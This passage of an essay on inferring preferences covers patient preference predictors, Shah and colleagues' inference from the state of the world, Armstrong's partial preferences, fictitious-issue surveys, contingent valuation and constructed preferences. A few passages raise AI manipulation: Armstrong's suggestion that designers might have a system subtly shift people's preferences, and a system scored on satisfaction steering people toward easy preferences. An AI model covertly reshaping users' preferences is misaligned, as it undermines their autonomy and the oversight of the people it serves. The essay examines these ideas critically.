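In 2014, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more refined version of the rule, called the Patient Preference Predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes the plan, in which large surveys would ask people what treatment they would want in various situations, as well as their age, religion, education, health, general attitudes and experience of illness. A statistical model would then use the answers of similar people to estimate what a particular patient would want.

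Starke and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, built what they call the first working patient preference predictor that uses machine learning. They used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of older people to predict whether each one would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic facts, another used information likely to be in medical records, and a third used richer information about the person's preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, but the best accuracy was only 70.6%. The test also covered a single decision, one that many older people have thought about.

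Some critics think such predictions would fail to respect patients even if they were accurate. If doctors withdraw treatment from S because most young married women would refuse it, the decision probably matches what she would have chosen, but her own values played no part in it. Defenders can reply that the alternative is often the hospital's default policy or a guess by relatives, which may not reflect her values either. This reply is fair when there is no evidence about S herself, but it doesn't justify relying on statistics about young married women when there is personal evidence, such as a diary.

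The Personalized Patient Preference Predictor, or P4, is a response to this criticism. Its designers, led by Brian Earp, want to further train a large language model on material by or about the patient, such as emails, health records, questionnaires and interviews. They call the result a digital psychological twin and expect it to predict the patient's choice from the patient's own preferences. Nobody has yet tested a full version. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) answer the published objections and say they are working on a prototype.

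One objection is that respecting a patient means understanding why they want something, which a language model may be unable to do. Earp and colleagues reply that it is useful to know whether a grandfather would want treatment in a coma even if nobody knows his reasons. They add that a P4 could show people evidence to assess, such as an old email in which a man said he would never want to live without being able to communicate. I find the first reply convincing for a decision he had already made, but for a situation he never considered, his reasons are often the only thing that could make one prediction better than another.

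Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, two of the critics who also worked on the Swiss study, worry that the model would fall back on the most common view in its original training data, even if the patient held the opposite one. Earp and colleagues regard this as a technical problem, since engineers can control how strongly the personal material changes the model. They may be right, but *Who Gets the Kidney?* suggests that the problem is real, at least when the person's choices are given to the model only in its instructions.

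Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that if the patient's emails and records contain evidence about the decision, the family can read it themselves, along with the date and context that further training strips away. If they contain none, the model will use correlations from the general population and present the result as the patient's own view. For example, if people who often order Chinese food and watch horror films tend to refuse life support, the model might predict that a woman who does both would refuse it. Marchegiani proposes a search tool that would find the patient's relevant statements and show them word for word, leaving the family and doctors to interpret them.

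The dilemma is sharpest when the patient either stated a preference or left nothing relevant. Most unconsidered outcomes fall between these cases. S may never have mentioned feeding tubes but may have written about her grandmother's last years, her faith and her fear of being a burden. Marchegiani counts such remarks as relevant evidence, so the search tool would find them, but someone would still have to work out what they imply about feeding tubes. Only a test can show whether a grieving husband or a model would do this better, and the test would need people who have not yet considered the decision.

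In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) had 15 people train an AI agent to speak for them in planning their future care, and found 86.7% agreement with the agent. That is higher than the 68% average for surrogates, but the participants had shaped the agent themselves and could see what it said before agreeing, whereas the surrogate studies compared answers that patients and their surrogates had given separately.

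### What an intact vase shows

People also leave evidence of what they want in their surroundings. A hospital visitor who has never met S could learn something about her from the running shoes by the door of her flat and her well-watered plants. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019). In their main example, Alice tells a household robot to go to a purple door but forgets to add that it shouldn't break the vase on the way. The robot can work this out because Alice has been walking around the room for some time and the vase is still intact.

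The inference is another application of Bayes' rule. For each hypothesis $\theta$ about what Alice cares about, the robot asks how likely the room would be to look as it does now. Many different histories could have led to the present state $s_0$, so the robot adds up their probabilities:

$$P(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau} P(\tau \mid \theta)$$

where $\tau$ runs over every history that ends in $s_0$. Suppose Alice has crossed the room ten times, and that if she didn't care about the vase, she would have had a one-in-two chance of knocking it over on each crossing. The vase would then have survived with a probability of about one in a thousand. If she does care, it was almost certain to survive. A robot that began with even odds should now be about 99.9% sure that she cares. The carpets tell it very little, because they would look much the same whether or not she liked walking on them.

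Shah and colleagues tested the algorithm in small grid worlds. In the most revealing test, a toy train stops if it goes ten steps without a new battery. There were two batteries at the start, but the robot finds only one, and the train is still running. The robot is told only to go to the purple door. A robot that did only that let the train stop. So did robots using two older safety methods, which discourage any large change to the surroundings and therefore treated using up the last battery as damage. Shah and colleagues' robot inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, so it delivered the battery as well as going to the door.

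But it also inferred that Alice disliked batteries. From what the robot could see, she would have behaved almost identically whether she wanted to keep the train running or get rid of batteries. The mistake did no harm here, since both desires called for putting the battery in the train. In a house with spare batteries and no train, it might have led the robot to throw the batteries away.

The results also depend on how long the robot thinks Alice has been there. A vase that has survived for a year is stronger evidence that she wants it intact than one that has survived for an hour. For a basket with two apples in it, more time weakens the evidence that she wants apples. If Alice picked them in a few minutes, she probably wants apples, but if she had all day, she can't have wanted them much.

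These experiments gave the robot a complete description of how its world works and a list of the features that might matter, neither of which it would have in a real house. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) removed some of this help by training models to reconstruct the past, working backwards step by step from the present state. It also concluded that the state of the world can't completely replace other information about what people want.

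### Why an intact moon shows nothing

In one of Shah and colleagues' tests, the vase stands far from any route Alice would have taken, but on the robot's way to its goal. The vase would have survived whether or not she cared about it, so its survival is no evidence either way. The robot gave the vase a weight close to zero and walked straight over it. This is the same problem as in the example of the two clean routes, except that the evidence here is the state of a room rather than a record of choices.

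The robot did better when it didn't know where Alice had started. If it treated every starting point as equally likely, some of the histories it considered took her past the vase, and the robot then avoided breaking it. That was the right action, but the evidence for it came from walks Alice never took. A sensible prior about how people feel about their vases would have given the robot a better reason to avoid breaking this one.

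The moon is like the far-away vase, except that nobody could have broken it. It is there without any human effort, so a system that learned only from the state of the world would have no evidence that anyone wants it there. Shah and colleagues make the same point about oxygen. People want the air to contain oxygen, but they didn't put it there, so the algorithm would not infer that they want it. Shah and colleagues think this limitation matters little for household robots but may matter for more capable systems, which could change things that no person has ever been able to affect. To infer that people want to keep the moon, a system has to reason from their other values, such as their dependence on the tides or their pleasure in the night sky.

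The remote lake is evidence of what people want, like the vase, if a town voted against a dam or somebody pays a warden to look after it. If it survived because nobody had any use for the land, it is no more evidence than the moon is. But even the vote and the warden's pay only show what the people who voted or paid want. A man who has never heard of the lake did nothing to preserve it, so the system still needs a reason to assume that he resembles the people who did.

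Inferring what people want from bad states of the world requires even more care. A river can stay dirty for decades even though nearly everyone living beside it wants it clean, because no one can clean it alone. A system that assumed people could have changed whatever they disliked would conclude that they didn't mind the dirty river. So an intact vase is evidence that Alice wants it intact only to the extent that she could have affected it and knew it was there.

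The scorpion case shows how a system can combine evidence from people's surroundings with evidence from other people. In a city without scorpions, a system can learn nothing about a bedroom's owner from the absence of scorpions. But where scorpions are common, many people seal the gaps under their doors and shake out their shoes. A system could learn from those houses that people make an effort to keep scorpions away, and use this as its prior for someone who has never had to.

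### Where people divide

Other people's preferences are the best evidence of what someone wants when nearly everyone agrees. If half the population strongly wants something and the other half wants just as strongly to avoid it, the average preference is indifference, which describes nobody. For example, some people want a chatbot to seem human, and others find that objectionable. Even people who agree that it should be truthful may mean different things, since one wants a source for every claim while another wants to hear unpopular opinions. A chatbot designed for the average user could therefore disappoint most users.

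High accuracy can hide a similar problem. Shalowitz and colleagues cite a survey in which 75% of 1,311 American adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. A system that predicted refusal for everybody would be right about all of those people and wrong about everyone who would want treatment. Relatives who were right just as often might spread their mistakes more evenly, because some of them know that the patient disagrees with most people. Who bears the errors matters a great deal when a wrong prediction could end the life of someone who wanted to live.

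Sorting people into groups helps, but a hierarchical prior can still pull the estimate for a small group towards the majority's preference. Suppose that 80% of people overall want a certain treatment, and that the system treats each community as a draw from a population with $a = 40$ and $b = 10$. It asks ten members of a small religious community, and only two want the treatment. The formula gives (40 + 2)/(50 + 10), so the system estimates that 70% of the community want it, although eight of the ten members it asked did not. If it had asked 200 members and 40 had wanted the treatment, its estimate would be 32%. Collecting more data from the minority reduces this error, as does letting communities differ more in the model.

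Such data may be scarce or misleading. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that medical records often contain less information about what marginalised patients want. Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are also less likely than white patients to have orders telling doctors not to resuscitate them, partly because their preferences differ and partly because of mistrust of medicine that has historical causes. A model trained on those orders could predict that a patient wants every possible treatment when the patient actually fears neglect. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 people who had made decisions for a patient supported the idea of a predictor, but their main concerns included bias against minority groups and the possibility that hospitals would use predictions to deny expensive care.

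Even a good survey of a group also doesn't establish what each member wants. Shalowitz and colleagues imagine a finding that 90% of highly educated Native American men over 50 would refuse antibiotics for pneumonia if they had advanced Alzheimer's disease. They rightly call this strong evidence about one such man, but if doctors acted on it, a man in the other 10% would go untreated because of what people like him tend to want.

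A system can protect such people by properly weighing even a small amount of personal evidence. Most patients accept blood transfusions, but Jehovah's Witnesses generally refuse them. Suppose that 1% of patients would refuse, and that a note about their faith appears in the records of 90% of those patients and 0.5% of everyone else. Finding the note raises the probability of refusal from 1% to about 65%. But if the hospital had recorded the faith of only one in five of the patients who would refuse, the system would find no note for the other four and would predict that they wanted blood. Doctors therefore have good reason to ask patients about transfusions while they can still answer, even though 99% would accept one.

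## When a question or a threat creates the desire

A doctor can ask whether a patient would accept a blood transfusion, because most people already have some idea what a transfusion is and why somebody might refuse one. Answers about an outcome people have never considered are harder to interpret, because people may form the desire while answering. Describing the outcome as a threat raises the same problem. A man who reads that developers are about to drain a remote lake may discover that he cares about it, or he may start to care because of the way he heard the news.

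### Partial preferences and one-step hypotheticals

Stuart Armstrong, who showed with Mindermann that behaviour alone can't reveal what a person wants, has since proposed a research agenda for working out a person's utility function at a given time. It starts from what he calls partial preferences, which compare two versions of a situation in the person's mental model that differ in one respect. Examples are wanting to be rich and not poor, and thinking that an embarrassing accident is worse if there are witnesses. Each partial preference is weighted by how strongly the person feels it. An algorithm would group similar partial preferences, extend each group to situations the person has never imagined, put them all on a common scale and add them up.

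Armstrong accepts that treating these comparisons as the person's preferences is a normative assumption. The assumption gets around his earlier result, which was about what an observer can infer from people's behavior, because it concerns how people think.

People have very few of their partial preferences in mind at once. A woman explaining an idea to a colleague isn't thinking about her taste in music, although she could describe it immediately if he asked. In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, Armstrong proposes including the judgments she would make after a short intervention, such as a friend's question, an email or something on a background television. She would only have to imagine the situation and judge it, without saying anything. Nobody could carry out all the possible interventions, so an AI system would have to estimate their results.

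A one-step hypothetical is a brief question about a hypothetical situation that is new to the person. Armstrong's example is whether Neanderthals should have human rights if someone discovered a living tribe of them. The situation can be far from everyday life, but it must not need a long description, because that description could sway the answer.

Armstrong limits the questions because they can steer people's thinking and even create partial preferences where there were none. Longer conversations can create more extreme preferences. The danger is greater if the system asking the questions will later be scored on how well it satisfies the preferences it finds, because it could then score well by leading people towards preferences that are easy to satisfy. Armstrong therefore counts only a person's reaction to the first intervention within a short period, perhaps a week. He also gives less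 weight to reactions to extreme situations, where familiar concepts may no longer apply. A conscious plant, for example, might not be a plant in the sense people normally have in mind.

A short question can still set off a long chain of reasoning. *Simple and composite partial preferences* describes a case in which ten firefighters could enter the burning cathedral of Notre-Dame to save a relic, with a 10% chance that all ten would die. One person might judge at once that no object is worth a life. Another might consider how old the relic is, how many people would enjoy seeing it and how young the firefighters are. They might then calculate that the expected number of deaths is one, and decide against sending the firefighters in. Armstrong calls the second answer a collection of partial preferences connected by reasoning. The person may have had all these preferences for years, even though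 the conclusion is new.

A reader asked Armstrong whether such questions reveal hidden preferences or force people to make a choice, which they then stick to for consistency. He replied that it was a bit of both. He expects answers to new questions to contradict each other more often than answers to familiar ones, depending on wording and timing, but not to be random. To study how much of an answer people make up on the spot, survey researchers have asked about things that don't exist.

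### Opinions on imaginary laws

In a study published in 1980, the political scientist George Bishop and his colleagues asked Americans whether the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which the researchers had made up, should be repealed. About a third of respondents gave a firm opinion, according to a University of Cincinnati news item (2019). Bishop called these answers pseudo-opinions and blamed social pressure.

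The pressure seems to matter, since many of the opinions disappear when people have an easy way to avoid giving one. HuffPost reports that in one of Bishop's experiments, offering the answer "haven't thought much about this issue" cut the share with an opinion from 24% to 4%. When HuffPost and the polling company YouGov repeated the question online, with "unsure" as an option, 15% took a side. A British version got opinions from 18%, with exactly half of them in favour of repeal, according to Jones, in *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?*

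The political scientist Philip Converse suggested in the 1960s that people without a real opinion answer as if they were flipping a mental coin. Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious issues revisited*, found evidence against this. In 2006, interviewers asked people across Britain whether they supported a Monetary Control Bill or an Agricultural Trade Bill, neither of which existed. Only 15% took a side on the first and 11% on the second, partly because many chose "neither support nor oppose". But Labour supporters were significantly more likely than others to support the Agricultural Trade Bill. Sturgis and Smith think that respondents took it to be about aid and debt in poor countries, a prominent issue at the time on which the British left had a clear position.

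People who said they were interested in politics were also more likely to give an opinion, especially if the interviewer had asked about their interest first. They may have felt that someone who follows politics ought to have a view. People who did better on a short political quiz were less likely to give an opinion, though this result was statistically significant for only one of the two bills.

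The HuffPost survey shows how easily a cue can give people an opinion. Some respondents read that President Obama wanted to repeal the Public Affairs Act, and 39% of the Republicans among them disagreed, compared with 3% of the Democrats. Others read that Republicans in Congress wanted to repeal it, and 28% of the Democrats among them disagreed, compared with 4% of the Republicans.

An answer can reveal a general attitude even when the question created the specific desire it expresses. Nobody had a desire about the Public Affairs Act before the survey, but a Republican's distrust of Obama was probably real and much older. A system that recorded "wants to keep the Public Affairs Act" would be wrong, while one that recorded "tends to oppose what Obama proposes" would be right.

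Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, argue that something similar happens with real political issues. They think most people have conflicting feelings about most issues and don't have opinions as specific as the typical survey question. People answer from whichever considerations come to mind, so a small change in the questionnaire can change their answers without changing any of those considerations.

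*Is Public Opinion an Illusion?* (2007), a more optimistic reply to Bishop's later work, argues that well-designed questions generally reveal meaningful collective preferences, even on obscure subjects. This could be true even if many individual answers are unreliable, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average. That would be good enough for estimating what a country wants, but a system acting for one man must determine whether his own answer is reliable.

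### Paying for a place one will never see

Unlike the Public Affairs Act, a remote lake exists, and a survey can describe it to people who have never heard of it. The economist John Krutilla argued in 1967 that people may care about such places without using them. For example, some are glad that wilderness survives even though they would hate to spend a night in it. Economists call this existence value or passive-use value. It rarely shows in what people buy, because they can value a lake's existence without buying anything.

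In contingent valuation, researchers use surveys to try to measure how much people value a resource. They describe a change to the resource and ask people how much they would pay to bring it about or prevent it. They then average the answers and multiply by the population to get a value for society as a whole, as the Cato Institute's *Misleading Quantification* explains. If 100 million households would pay an average of $30 each to protect a coastline, the total is $3 billion.

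Such totals matter in court. In 1986 the US Department of the Interior listed contingent valuation as a possible way to measure damage to natural resources, and in January 1994 another federal agency proposed using it for oil spills. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, researchers surveyed a national sample of American households to estimate what they would pay to prevent a similar spill. *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2003) describes the survey and defends its reliability. Most people in a national sample would never have visited the damaged coast, so a company could owe a large sum because of desires that people first expressed when answering a questionnaire.

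One way to check these answers is to see whether people offer more to save more. William Desvousges and colleagues asked shoppers at two malls what they would pay to stop migratory birds from dying in oil holding ponds. Some read that covering the ponds would save 2,000 birds a year, others 20,000 and others 200,000. The average offers were $80, $78 and $88. People offered only 10% more to save a hundred times as many birds, so the implied value of each bird fell from four cents to less than a twentieth of a cent. Peter Diamond and colleagues got a similar result for three wilderness areas in the western United States. The largest covered 1.3 million acres and the smallest 0.7 million, but the amounts people would pay to protect them did not differ significantly.

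Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch described a related problem, the embedding effect, in 1992. They asked some people about a public good and others about a larger good that included it, and the two groups offered about the same amount. But people who were asked about the larger good first offered much less for the smaller one than people who were asked only about the smaller one. If the same holds for lakes, someone might offer $50 for a lake when asked only about that lake, but $5 when first asked about every lake in the country.

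### What the sums express

One explanation is that people translate an attitude into dollars without thinking much about quantities. In *Determinants of Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, Kahneman and Ritov (1994) gave respondents a short headline about each of several threats and one sentence describing a proposed remedy. Some respondents named a sum, while others rated how they felt about the remedy. In *Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, the average sums for 16 threats to health or the environment correlated closely with ratings of each threat's importance. People also offered somewhat more when humans had caused the harm than when nature had.

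Kahneman and Knetsch suggested that people were buying moral satisfaction, a good feeling they could get as easily from saving a few birds as from saving many. Baron (1996) reports 11 experiments on this and other accounts. The results were generally inconsistent with the ideas that people offer money for a warm glow, that they see the payment as a contribution to a cause, or that they have a fixed budget for each kind of good. The results fitted better with the idea that people pay attention to the type of good and neglect the amount offered.

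If that is right, the man who offers $50 for the lake may have cared about wild places for years and made up only the number. His answer is reasonable evidence that he would rather the lake survived, but poor evidence that he would give up $50 for it. To weigh the lake against his other desires, a system needs evidence of what he would give up.

### The defence and the continuing dispute

Supporters of contingent valuation concede that some surveys show this insensitivity to quantity. Richard Carson, who worked on the Exxon Valdez survey, argues in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* that the result is not general. He also points out that Exxon sponsored a well-known collection of critical research, and that several of the critics had testified for oil and chemical companies. These ties are a reason to check the studies carefully, but they don't show that the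 studies were wrong.

The bird study has a more specific weakness. Its questionnaire also gave each number of birds as a percentage of the population: much less than 1% for 2,000 birds, less than 1% for 20,000 and about 2% for 200,000. Shoppers who paid more attention to the percentages than to the numbers would have had little reason to change their offers.

Bishop (2018), an economist and not the pollster who invented the Public Affairs Act, argues that the embedding effect extends beyond good causes. It also occurs with private goods, which are unlikely to make anyone feel morally satisfied, and in experiments where people spend real money. So a person who doesn't adjust their offer to the quantity may still want the thing but be bad at pricing it.

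The quality of the sample may matter too. *Estimating the Benefits to Florida Households from Avoiding Another Gulf Oil Spill* compared two samples of Florida residents surveyed about the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill, one selected by probability methods and the other made up of internet volunteers. Only the probability sample passed a test of whether people would pay more for more protection, and the volunteers may have overstated what they would pay. But good sampling doesn't always give a clear result. In *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, Lopes and Kipperberg (2020) asked people what they would pay to prevent oil spills of four sizes in Arctic Norway, and their initial analysis was ambiguous about whether size made a difference.

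Researchers are still arguing about how to test the method. In 2015, Desvousges and two colleagues published a study that used an adding-up test, which checks whether the amounts people offer for separate parts of a good add up to what they offer for the whole. The economist John Whitehead criticised the study, and they replied that he had made a dozen mistakes. Whitehead (2024) admits one but says correcting it doesn't change his conclusions, and he defends most of the other 11 as standard practice.

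Neither test can show whether people wanted to save the birds before the survey. Passing the tests shows that a person's answers fit together, which is useful, but answers based on a new desire can fit together just as well as answers based on an old one. Someone who first starts to care about birds halfway through a questionnaire may still care more about saving 200,000 birds than 2,000, and offer more money to save the larger number.

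### Threats and the endowment effect

Many of these surveys ask people to imagine losing something, and people generally react more strongly to losses than to equal gains. Knetsch says almost every test has found this, and quotes an estimate that people commonly value a loss at four to fifteen times the corresponding gain. At those ratios, a man who would pay $20 to save the lake would demand $80 to $300 to let it go. People's tendency to value something more once they have it is called the endowment effect.

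Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler ran the best-known experiments, which are reprinted in *Advances in Behavioral Economics* (Camerer, Loewenstein and Rabin, 2003). In one, students who had just received a coffee mug named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Students without a mug said, for each of a range of prices, whether they would rather have a mug or the money. Both groups would leave with either a mug or some cash, so they faced the same outcomes. But the median owner wanted $7.12 for the mug, while the median student without one would take the money once it reached $3.12.

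The lower price shows that people who didn't own a mug still wanted one to some extent. Ownership more than doubled the price, so the prospect of losing the mug seems to have strengthened an existing desire. The experiment doesn't show that this prospect can create a desire in someone who had no interest in mugs.

Later studies suggest that the size of the effect depends on the procedure. Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler (2005) gave participants training, paid practice and anonymity, and found no gap between buyers' and sellers' prices for mugs. Andrea Isoni, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden (2011) confirmed that result but found a persistent gap for lottery tickets under the same conditions. John List (2003) found that inexperienced sports memorabilia traders were reluctant to swap an object they had just received, while experienced dealers swapped much more readily. Few people have any experience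 of giving up a lake, so a survey about losing one is likely to get inflated answers. Asking instead whether people would rather have the lake or a sum of money might help, as it did with the mugs.

### Reactance

A threat may also make people want something because they resent the interference. In the 1960s, the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed that when people feel someone is restricting their freedom, they become motivated to restore it and want the forbidden option more. He called this reactance, and it could explain why the man suddenly wanted the clock in his attic.

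In the early 1970s, Miami banned phosphate detergents, but Tampa did not. Michael Mazis and colleagues found that shoppers in Miami rated these detergents more highly than shoppers in Tampa did. This fits Brehm's theory, but the researchers couldn't assign the ban at random, so the cities may have differed in other ways. Even if the ban caused the difference, it probably strengthened a preference for a familiar product.

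Another famous result did not hold up. In 1972, Richard Driscoll and colleagues reported that couples whose parents interfered more in their relationship came to love each other more over the following months. They called this the Romeo and Juliet effect. Colleen Sinclair and colleagues repeated the study in 2014 and found no such effect, and that disapproval from family and friends went along with less love.

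There is some evidence that threats strengthen desires, but much less that they create them from nothing. Most participants had some interest in the mug, the detergent or the partner before the threat. None of these studies tested whether a threat can work like Martin's electro-fink.

Reactance could also hide a desire. Armstrong expects that if an AI system tells people "this is what you really prefer", they will almost inevitably say no. They might object to a machine imposing the answer but still want the outcome it described. He suggests that designers confident in the answer might want the system to subtly shift people's preferences towards it. A commenter replied that people who discovered this would trust the system less and rebel more.

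### An experiment to tell them apart

An experiment could show whether an alarming message reveals, strengthens or creates a desire, at least for groups of people. Suppose researchers have records of who gave money to conservation before anyone mentioned the lake. They randomly assign people to read either a plain paragraph about a plan to drain it or an emotional appeal containing the same facts. A month later, everyone gets $20 to divide among the lake and several other causes.

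| Made-up results | Share giving to the lake after the plain paragraph | Share giving after the appeal | Average gift among givers, plain paragraph | Average gift among givers, appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier donors to conservation | 60% | 60% | $5 | $9 |
| Everyone else | 10% | 40% | $5 | $5 |

Among the earlier donors, the appeal didn't change how many gave, but it increased how much they gave. It seems to have strengthened a desire that the facts alone were enough to bring out. Among everyone else, it led another 30 in every hundred to give, none of whom had shown any concern for conservation before. For many of them, the appeal may have created the desire.

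The plain paragraph could also create a desire, so a third group should hear nothing about the lake until the final choice. If its members give as much as those who read the paragraph, the first mention of the lake probably had no lasting effect. The final choice still has to mention the lake, so no version of this experiment can show what people want without drawing their attention to the lake.

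It also can't fully classify any one person. Someone who gave after the appeal might have given after the plain paragraph too, and some people with no record of donations may have cared about wild places but had no money to spare. Researchers could reduce the second problem with other evidence from before the experiment, such as whether people had volunteered or spent their holidays outdoors.

### Constructed preferences

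A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering a question or facing a choice, instead of recalling one they already had. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic helped establish the idea with experiments on gambling in the early 1970s. They offered people two bets, one with a high chance of a small prize and the other with a lower chance of a bigger prize. Many people chose the safer bet but set a higher price on the riskier one. If they had already ranked the two bets in their minds, they should have favored the same bet both times. A likely explanation is that setting a price makes people think about the size of the prize, while choosing makes them think about their chance of winning.

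In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) apply this view to AI. They argue that most alignment research treats preferences as fixed targets, although decades of work in psychology and economics suggest that people form and revise them through interaction. They cite Kahneman and Amos Tversky's finding that people view a medical treatment more favourably when its results are described in terms of survival instead of deaths, even though the probabilities are the same. Kanwal and Tran conclude that "elicitation is itself an intervention in preference formation".

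There is evidence that choosing can change what people want. After a choice, people often value the option they took more and the one they rejected less, especially when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. This is a particular problem for outcomes people haven't considered, because the less a person has thought about something, the more a system needs to ask, and the more likely it is that making them choose will change what they want.

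Some of the things people want are easier to change than others. Kanwal and Tran divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, goals that are means to other ends, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values such as security. Values can change, but they tend to last longer than short-term wants. This fits the surveys, in which people formed their views about a particular bill from political loyalties they already had.

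The constructed-preference view therefore doesn't rule out latent desires. The woman who has never thought about a scorpion in her bedroom has to construct her answer when asked, but she constructs it from an aversion and a belief she already had. A gambler who prices a bet highly because the question made him focus on the prize has much less basis for his answer. A system looking for a latent desire needs to know what the person constructed the answer from, so it should ask for reasons as well as an answer. The person could make up the reasons too, but the system can check them against what the person said and did earlier.

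One commenter on Armstrong's agenda argued that people are clusters of atoms that have preferences only relative to some model of them, so there are no "actual preferences" against which a system could check its conclusions. Armstrong agrees that his method constructs a utility function instead of discovering one, but he still wants it to approximate the inconsistent preferences people have. Even if the commenter is right, researchers can test whether a question changed people's later choices by comparing people who heard it with people who didn't.

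### When an AI system asks the questions

Kanwal and Tran propose treating alignment as a control problem, in which a system's actions change both the world and what people want. Designers would then have to consider how a person's preferences develop over time as well as whether the system satisfies them. Kanwal and Tran want preferences to change in ways that people endorse on reflection, with limits on manipulation.

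Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish manipulation from permissible changes in preference. They point out that people have preferences about how their preferences form. Someone may be happy to acquire a taste by learning about a subject but object to acquiring it through subliminal messages, because they could not understand why they had it. By this standard, a shopping assistant may tell a woman buying boots what lug depth is and let her decide whether it matters. It would be harder to defend repeatedly asking her how afraid she is of falling off a mountain to sell her a more expensive pair.

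Recent studies in which AI systems ask people what they want give little evidence about how much the questions change the answers. Saracay and colleagues' simulated shoppers had fixed preferences, so no question could change what they wanted. Sim and colleagues' participants may have agreed with their AI agents partly because of what the agents said. Li and colleagues' participants mostly gave the same answers two weeks later, but people can keep an opinion they first formed during a survey.

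A direct test could use real buyers of hiking boots. Everyone would read the same short explanation of lug depth and weight. A chatbot would then ask one randomly chosen group how much they cared about lug depth, ask another about weight, and ask a third nothing. All three groups would choose from the same ten pairs, and researchers would use the softmax rule to estimate how much lug depth mattered to each group. Suppose the estimate was 1.0 for the group asked nothing and 1.6 for the group asked about lug depth. The question would then have added 0.6, and a chatbot that used the higher figure to recommend boots would be partly satisfying a preference it had created.

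## Limits on attributing desires

If a question about lug depth can make a buyer care more about it, a stronger intervention could make her care about almost anything. She would want a teaspoon of sand if someone offered her $10,000 for one, and would want the sand far away if someone convinced her it was radioactive. Neither reaction reveals a desire about sand that she has today, so a system that infers desires from how people would react needs a rule for which reactions count as evidence of existing desires.

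### The argument from excess

Under the most permissive rule, a person wants an outcome if there is any circumstance in which they would want it. Bribes, threats, friends' opinions or prolonged persuasion could lead someone to want nearly any outcome or its opposite, so the rule implies that everyone wants nearly everything and its opposite. The resulting list of desires is almost the same for every person, so it doesn't help a system that is trying to act for one of them.

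Bribes work through things the buyer already wants, but other triggers don't have to. *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (Heathwood, 2019) discusses Derek Parfit's example of a drug that makes people wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection, though the injections are neither pleasant nor painful. The drug would presumably work on anyone, so the generous rule implies that we all want injections of a drug we have never heard of.

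De Font-Reaulx's definition is much narrower, because it considers only how the person would judge an outcome on encountering it. But the encounter can change the person. Anyone already hooked on Parfit's drug would judge the next injection very favourably, so the definition seems to imply that they valued it even before they were addicted. When his definition and his formula disagree, the formula is the better guide, because it uses the values and beliefs the person has beforehand. Someone who expects to become addicted and hates the idea will give the injection a negative value.

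### Five candidate limits

The table lists five ways to narrow the generous rule and applies them to the four test cases.

| A system may attribute the desire only if | Scorpion | Unfamiliar cat | Remote lake | Advertised product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| something in the person's present psychology explains the response | Yes | Yes, if she is fond of cats in general | Yes, if he cares about wild places | Usually |
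| the trigger supplies only information or attention | Yes | Probably | Yes after a plain description, no after an emotional appeal | Only if the advertisement informs her |
| the response is stable across wordings and routes | Yes | Probably | Perhaps for saving the lake, but not for the sum | No, if only this campaign works |
| the desire follows from values and beliefs already established | Yes | Doubtful | Yes, if there is evidence that he cares about wild places | Only if the product serves an end she already has |
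| the attribution improves prediction enough to justify the added complexity | Not yet | Not yet for this kind of cat | Not before he answers | Only once she has seen the campaign |

### Present psychology and new information

The first limit is based on Lewis's account of dispositions, on which a glass is fragile because of some property it has now. Similarly, a system may attribute a desire to a person only if something about her now explains how she would react. The woman already wishes to avoid stings, and this explains how she would react to a scorpion, so a system may say that she wants it kept out. Most advertisements also pass this test. A perfume advertisement, for example, works on a wish to be admired that the customer had long before she saw it.

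The limit is too permissive if any explanation will do. The brain mechanisms that Parfit's drug acts on are part of a person's present psychology, and they would explain the craving. A better limit would require the person's present state to give them what they see as a reason to want the outcome. Few people want anything that would make a lifelong addiction look attractive, so the injection fails this stricter test. The perfume still passes if the customer thinks it will make her admired, even if she thinks so only because of the advertisement.

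The second limit is that a trigger may give the person true information or draw their attention to it, but may not add a motive. We can attribute to the shopper a desire for the chair that would ease her bad back, but not for the perfume if it won't make anyone admire her. This limit comes from philosophers who judge a person's good by their informed desires, and the rule that one-step hypotheticals must be short has a similar purpose.

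Information and motives are hard to separate in practice. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) imagines that he would love pineapple if he tried it but has no desire for it now. His first bite would teach him what pineapple tastes like and also make him want more.

Even accurate information can produce contrary desires. Suppose a man has never considered having his gallbladder removed. If his doctor calmly described the operation and its benefits, he would want it. If he first watched a film of a surgeon doing it, he would be too disgusted to agree. Because the doctor's description and the film are both accurate, this limit reduces the excess of attributed desires but still lets the system credit him with both wanting the operation and wanting to avoid it.

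### Stability and derivation

Survey researchers would suggest asking the question in several ways, because answers that depend on the wording are weak evidence of anything lasting. This would usually catch someone who answered at random, since random answers to five yes-or-no versions would all agree only one time in 16. It would not catch someone who followed a cue, such as which party supports the lake.

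The third limit also allows Parfit's injection, since people would crave the drug however they first came to take it. And it can exclude a real desire. A widower may tell his children and his doctor, and write on a questionnaire, that he would not like to marry again, but admit to one old friend that he would. If he is honest only with the friend, a system that requires stability will exclude his desire to remarry.

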